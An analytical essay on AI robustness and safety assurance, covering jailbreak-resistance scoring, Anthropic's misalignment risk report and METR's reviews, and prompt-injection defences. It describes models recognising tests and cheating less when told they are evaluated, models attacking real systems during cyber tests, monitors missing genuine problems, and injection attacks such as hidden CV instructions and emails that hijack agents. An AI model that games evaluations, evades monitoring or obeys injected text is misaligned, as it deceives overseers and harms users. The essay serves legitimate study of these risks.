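|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day, to more than six months | 0–19 |
| Expertise | Layperson, to experts in several fields | 0–8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, to closely guarded design secrets | 0–11 |
| Access | Unlimited, to difficult | 0–10 |
| Equipment | Standard, to several kinds of custom-built device | 0–9 |

A product's grade depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works against it. If that attack scores below 10, the product earns no rating. The product counts as resisting attackers of basic potential if the score is at least 10, enhanced-basic from 14, moderate from 20 and high from 25.

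Nobody issues such grades for language models, but we can estimate them roughly from the hours testers spent on Anthropic's classifiers. We assume the attacker is an expert (6 points) who works 40 hours a week, with public knowledge, free access and an ordinary computer (0 points each). The universal jailbreaks of the original classifiers took 27 hours on average, which is less than a week and adds 1 point. The total is 7, too low for any rating. The 100-hour jailbreak of the exchange classifier took two and a half weeks, which adds 4 points instead. That total is 10, just enough for the basic level.

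Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final version in 1,700 hours, so there is no attack to score. But that result is compatible with one success every 570 hours, or a little over three months' work for one person. An attack that took that long would score 13 points for time and 19 in total, one point below the threshold for moderate resistance.

The scale counts calendar time, so an attack gets fewer points when more people share the work. Ten equally skilled people could do 570 hours of work in a week and a half, which would reduce the points for time from 13 to 2 and the total to 8, too low for any rating. Attackers who use AI agents can divide the work even more easily. A scale for language models should therefore count the total hours of skilled work, or their cost.

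It should also score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, as evaluators of smart cards already do, because a published jailbreak is easy to copy. A grade would apply only to the version tested, and developers often change their models and classifiers. Even so, a buyer would learn more from "resists an expert for 500 hours" than from "robust", and other testers could try to disprove the claim.

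### Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough

Developers of the most capable language models have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment applies to models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable model for internal use only.

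Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Honest mistakes do not count. The company divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that appear in many situations (pervasive), and unknown problems that appear only in particular circumstances (context-dependent). For each, it considers

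risk = probability that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight claims fill in the terms:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harmful actions without revealing it in their written reasoning.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
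4. The expected harm from severe misalignment limited to particular contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The list of threats that Anthropic considered is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

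Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" previously. It attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the disclosures but finds many of the arguments weaker than expected. Thezvi objects to claim 6 because pervasive misalignment would be unknown only if Anthropic had failed to detect it, and a company can hardly count on containing what it has not detected. Claim 7 relies on a list of eight pathways to disaster, such as planting flaws in safety research or copying a model out of the company. Arguments against those eight do little to rule out any pathway missing from the list.

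The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Automated monitors read samples of what the models do inside Anthropic, and a second stage removes false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. In the cybersecurity tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

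There is also no agreed boundary between "very low" and "low", whereas aviation has numerical limits. Two people can therefore accept all eight of Anthropic's claims and still disagree about the rating.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

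An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding once models improve enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A year later, models seemed closer to the point where such an argument fails. An internal Anthropic test measures how often a model finds the cause of research problems that the company's staff had already solved, excluding those an earlier model solved reliably. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3 percent and Model 2 on 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

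METR has been more critical of the argument about automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's evaluators had much more access to private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

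These reviews are useful partly because the reviewers disagreed with the developer in public, but the terms of the October review were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced better terms for future work. A team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. The developer normally pays for a Common Criteria evaluation too, but these evaluations depend less on the developer's goodwill because a certification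 body supervises the laboratory.

### Models that recognise a test

Claims about a model's alignment rely heavily on tests of its behaviour, but recent models often recognise these tests. US regulators revealed a similar problem with cars in 2015. Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. A language model can learn what tests look like from its training data, without anyone installing software to detect them.

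In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured how often the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that both conditions were met. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

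These percentages do not show how much better or worse the model behaved as a result, which is cheema's main complaint. If a model recognised a random 43 percent of tests and never misbehaved in those, the tests would find only 57 percent of the true failure rate, and multiplying the result by about 1.75 would correct it. But recognition is probably not random. Scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible tend to look staged, so the most important results may be the most distorted, and no simple multiplier can correct them.

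A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative and tested the line in only one environment.

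Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models that believed they were in a simulation attacked real systems. Assessors therefore have to measure how much believing it is being tested changes a model's behaviour, for example by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. US and European regulators responded to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests partly by testing cars on the road. An image classifier with no concept of a test does not have this problem, so in this respect a pedestrian detector's test score is better evidence of how it will behave in use than a chatbot's.

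### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases worsen confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would instead have engineers look for ways a system could become unsafe.

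Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

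Defenders reply that the bias comes from people and incentives, and that a manufacturer who follows a checklist such as DO-178C also wants to pass. The checklist also rests on an argument, but nobody has to write it down, which makes it hard to challenge. Newer methods require authors to challenge their own arguments. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors must look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one.

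Both sides can find support in Anthropic's report. Because the company wrote down eight separate claims, outsiders could say exactly which ones they rejected. The report also has a section that lists defeaters, though it doesn't call them that. For example, covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, or models may recognise tests more often than it believes. But thezvi complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Listing a defeater does little good unless somebody with the authority to reject the argument decides whether the response to it is adequate.

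### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems. Where appropriate, they also need measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

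The article contains no numbers. Technical standards are supposed to explain what "appropriate" means, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft fall largely outside Article 15, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it updates their separate rules.

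Many providers will be able to assess their own products, but some products will need an outside inspector. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) describes how Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect cars and test solar panels, are preparing to certify AI. Their joint AI laboratory is still developing the criteria and test methods.

American law concentrates on the developers of frontier models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. At the federal level, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, including Anthropic, voluntarily pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external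 auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.

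## What experts expect and how earlier forecasts fared

Different experts blame deep learning's weaknesses on the design of today's networks, how developers train them, or a lack of safeguards around them. Few experts attach a date or a number to their expectations, so nobody can check more than a handful of them against what happened.

### A weakness built into language models

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection comes from the design of language models. The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language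 model receives the developer's instructions and outside text, such as a job applicant's CV, as one sequence and predicts what comes next, so a hidden line in the CV saying "approve this candidate" may work as an instruction.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so he advises limiting the damage it can do. For example, a model that reads text from a stranger should have only the powers one would give that stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

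Developers can't offer a guarantee because models receive instructions and other information in a single sequence, but this doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. People also receive both through the same eyes and ears, and they usually tell them apart. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, use the example of a drive-through worker whose customer orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because of instinct, social norms and workplace training, and stops to think when something seems wrong.

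In an essay published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but their own reasons don't support so strong a claim. They write that scientists don't know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They regard overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, which developers could presumably change. In 2024, Schneier still expected someone to eventually separate the data from the instructions, according to Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*.

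The essay also proposes that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. Anthropic's tests with reasoning switched on and off fit this only loosely, because extra time to reason made some models safer but not others.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, also blames the single sequence of text. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Fogel has doubts about the usual ways of limiting damage as well. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

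### Whether a theorem about jailbreaks applies

The reader who objected to the July post on Schneier on Security was right that a proof about jailbreaks doesn't necessarily apply to prompt injection. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An injected instruction may be as harmless in content as "send this file to Anna" and still be a problem because of who wrote it. A system that could reliably identify the source of every sentence could ignore the instruction without assessing its content.

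Another reader replied that two parties who share information can always hide a message from a third, as people have done with ciphers for thousands of years. That is a good argument against relying on a filter between the attacker and the model, but it doesn't prove that the model has to follow a message it has decoded.

Even if an agent knew the source of every sentence, a user could ask it to "do what Anna's email says", and it would have to decide which of the email's instructions the user would want it to follow. No existing agent does this reliably, but nobody has proved that an agent cannot do it well.

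### The case for symbolic components

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the US foreign-policy think tank New Lines Institute, recommends that the federal government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in safety-critical research of this kind over five years. Carchidi argues that benchmark scores have risen without any guarantee of performance in real use. A model fit for safety-critical work would have to be accurate and always give the same output for the same input. Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who contrasts the military's 30 years of research on drones with its lack of any research on generative AI before companies released it.

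These are good reasons to distrust current models, but weaker reasons to expect symbolic components to fix them. An ordinary image classifier can give the same wrong answer every time it sees a particular adversarial image. Cummings's history supports longer testing for any technology. Symbolic rules for driving, like runtime monitors, would still depend on a network to recognise pedestrians.

One of Carchidi's examples also has more than one possible remedy. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the street at dead traffic lights. The power cut was a common-cause failure because it made many cars need help at once, and the company's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed. Better rules for dead lights might have helped, but so might more staff.

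Symbolic components have worked well where people could specify exactly what to check. CaMeL's interpreter limits what a hijacked agent can do, and Lean can check a proof that a network wrote. Carchidi's proposal is most promising for tasks like these and least promising for perception.

### How much systems engineering needs from the network

The National Academies committee is the best-known supporter of closing the gap through system design, but it also wants the network itself to change. It found that learned components "must be redesigned to maintain verified levels of accuracy" throughout their operational domain. It wants them to report their uncertainty about each input and detect inputs they can't handle reliably. It also wants engineers to be able to trace an error to the training data or to conditions outside the domain.

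The committee also proposes an "outer loop", in which the system detects new situations, and engineers then collect data on them and retrain the network. It acknowledges that novelty detection works only if the training data vary in all the ways that matter, and that engineers cannot check this before deployment.

System design therefore depends more on progress in machine learning than the usual summary of the committee's position suggests. The report also focuses on physical systems such as cars and medical robots, so its conclusions apply to email assistants only by analogy.

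### The case for training and investment

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but the company expects to keep reducing the risk.

OpenAI is optimistic because it trains its browser agent against an automated attacker. Before choosing an attack, the attacker tries it in a simulator and reads the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one test, the attacker wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI expects the attacker to improve as the underlying models do.

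But better models will help criminals too, and criminals need only one attack that OpenAI has missed. Go programs went through similar training and still lost to new attackers. OpenAI's announcement gave no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the method had worked.

Anthropic did publish rates for its browser agent in late 2025, from tests with an adaptive attacker.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
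|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic called this significant progress, and the figures support that. The progress came from better safeguards. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4, while the improved safeguards cut the rate by at least 80 percent for every model. This is good evidence for investing in defences, but it gives little reason to expect newer models to become secure by themselves.

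OpenAI and Anthropic seem to differ on which defences deserve investment. OpenAI warns that filters that try to detect malicious text before it reaches the agent usually miss fully developed attacks. It describes a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing. Anthropic's products scan incoming text for hidden instructions, though they combine this with other safeguards.

### Where the experts disagree

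None of these experts expects a network that never fails, and most recommend some limits outside the network. They disagree about how low the failure rate can go and which uses would then be acceptable. Much of this disagreement is easy to miss because people apply different standards when they call the problem "solved". David C's standard is the database fix, which removes the cause of the attack, whereas a company selling an agent may be satisfied if attacks become rare and expensive.

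Counting the experts on each side would not settle the question, partly because their opinions are not independent. Carchidi relies heavily on the National Academies, and both David C and Fogel draw on Simon Willison's work. Some also have a commercial interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents and Fogel's employer sells protection for them. The experts' arguments help identify what to measure, such as whether a defence still works against attacks it was not trained on, but they are weak evidence of what the results will be.

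### A forecasting contest from 2021

Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to judge. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The first deadline produced these results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Forecast was |
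|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought were 90 percent likely to contain each result. The mathematics and exam scores fell outside those ranges. The other two results fell inside, but near the edges.

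The forecasters expected the robustness record to rise by 3.8 points, but it did not rise at all. It had stood at 66.58 percent since March 2021, and it passed the forecast level of 70.4 percent in 2023. In mathematics, by contrast, AI had almost reached the 52 percent that the forecasters expected for 2025.

The contest had only 60 to 70 participants, who earned about $20 per question on average, and its software limited how wide their forecast ranges could be. But lack of effort doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt paid a group with a good forecasting record about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the mathematics score in 2026. The group thought it about 75 percent likely that the 2026 score would be lower than the score already reached in 2022.

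Steinhardt's review of the second year covered only mathematics and exam questions, so the contest provides just one scored result on robustness. That result is consistent with robustness improving more slowly than ability, but one result cannot establish a pattern. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress in ability as well. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in one survey for the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 88 percent, while the actual score was 81 percent. The same survey's forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

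### Markets and polls on robustness

The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) concerns attackers who may alter a picture in any way, rather than only change each pixel slightly. The median answer from 79 forecasters was 6 October 2026. That date has passed, and the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still fails on a quarter of the images under a much more restricted attack.

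This doesn't make the forecasters wrong, because a median date is one they think has an even chance of being too early. When 77 people had answered on Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2024 to July 2029. The forecast will look clearly too optimistic only if July 2029 passes without a robust system.

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the published defences for image classifiers, asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) published the answers but considered it too early to grade them. In a small play-money market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, traders forecast when a leading model that anyone can download will resist jailbreaks and prompt injection about as well as Linux or Chrome resists attack today. In September 2025, they put the chance at 22 percent by January 2026, 51 percent by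 January 2027 and 83 percent by January 2030.

The 51 percent now looks far too high, because less than a month remains and the model would have to be available for some time without researchers publishing a way to break it. The prices also imply that, if no such model existed at the start of a given year, the chance of one appearing that year would be 37 percent in 2026, 12 percent in 2027 and 44 percent in 2028. These odd swings probably reflect a handful of traders rather than a considered view.

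Researchers have done better at predicting the kind of harm. In the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, taken around a leading machine-learning conference, eleven people predicted that injected instructions would lead a coding agent to install vulnerable software, and eleven predicted the theft of confidential data. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have allowed such a theft.

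### Prompt injection a year later

The predictions from December 2025 have held up so far, but they were easy to satisfy. OpenAI expected risk to fall without a complete solution, and no measured success rate could prove that one will never exist.

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's "auto mode" was on. Without it, 3.7 percent succeeded. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, the result with auto mode on would be consistent with up to 2.3 percent of such scenarios being vulnerable. Willison (2026) has since discussed work on breaking auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent.

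Comparing these figures with older ones can overstate a year's progress, because the tests use different attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7 percent in one attempt, 33.6 percent in ten and 63 percent in a hundred. On Gray Swan's July 2026 benchmark, Opus 5 had a rate of 0.2 percent in one attempt, which would be a 20-fold improvement. But Opus 4.5 itself had a rate of only 0.5 percent in Gray Swan's public competition, about a ninth of the 4.7 percent in the other test, so most of the apparent improvement could come from the choice of attacks.

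Comparisons on a single test are more reliable and show real gains, such as the fall of almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Yet a better-trained attacker beat Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. Optimists and pessimists can each cite a result that supports them, because neither side said in advance which test should count. To distinguish their views, a forecast would need to specify the product, the attacker's resources and the date. An example is the probability that ten experts with 1,000 hours each will fail to hijack a popular email agent in 2028.
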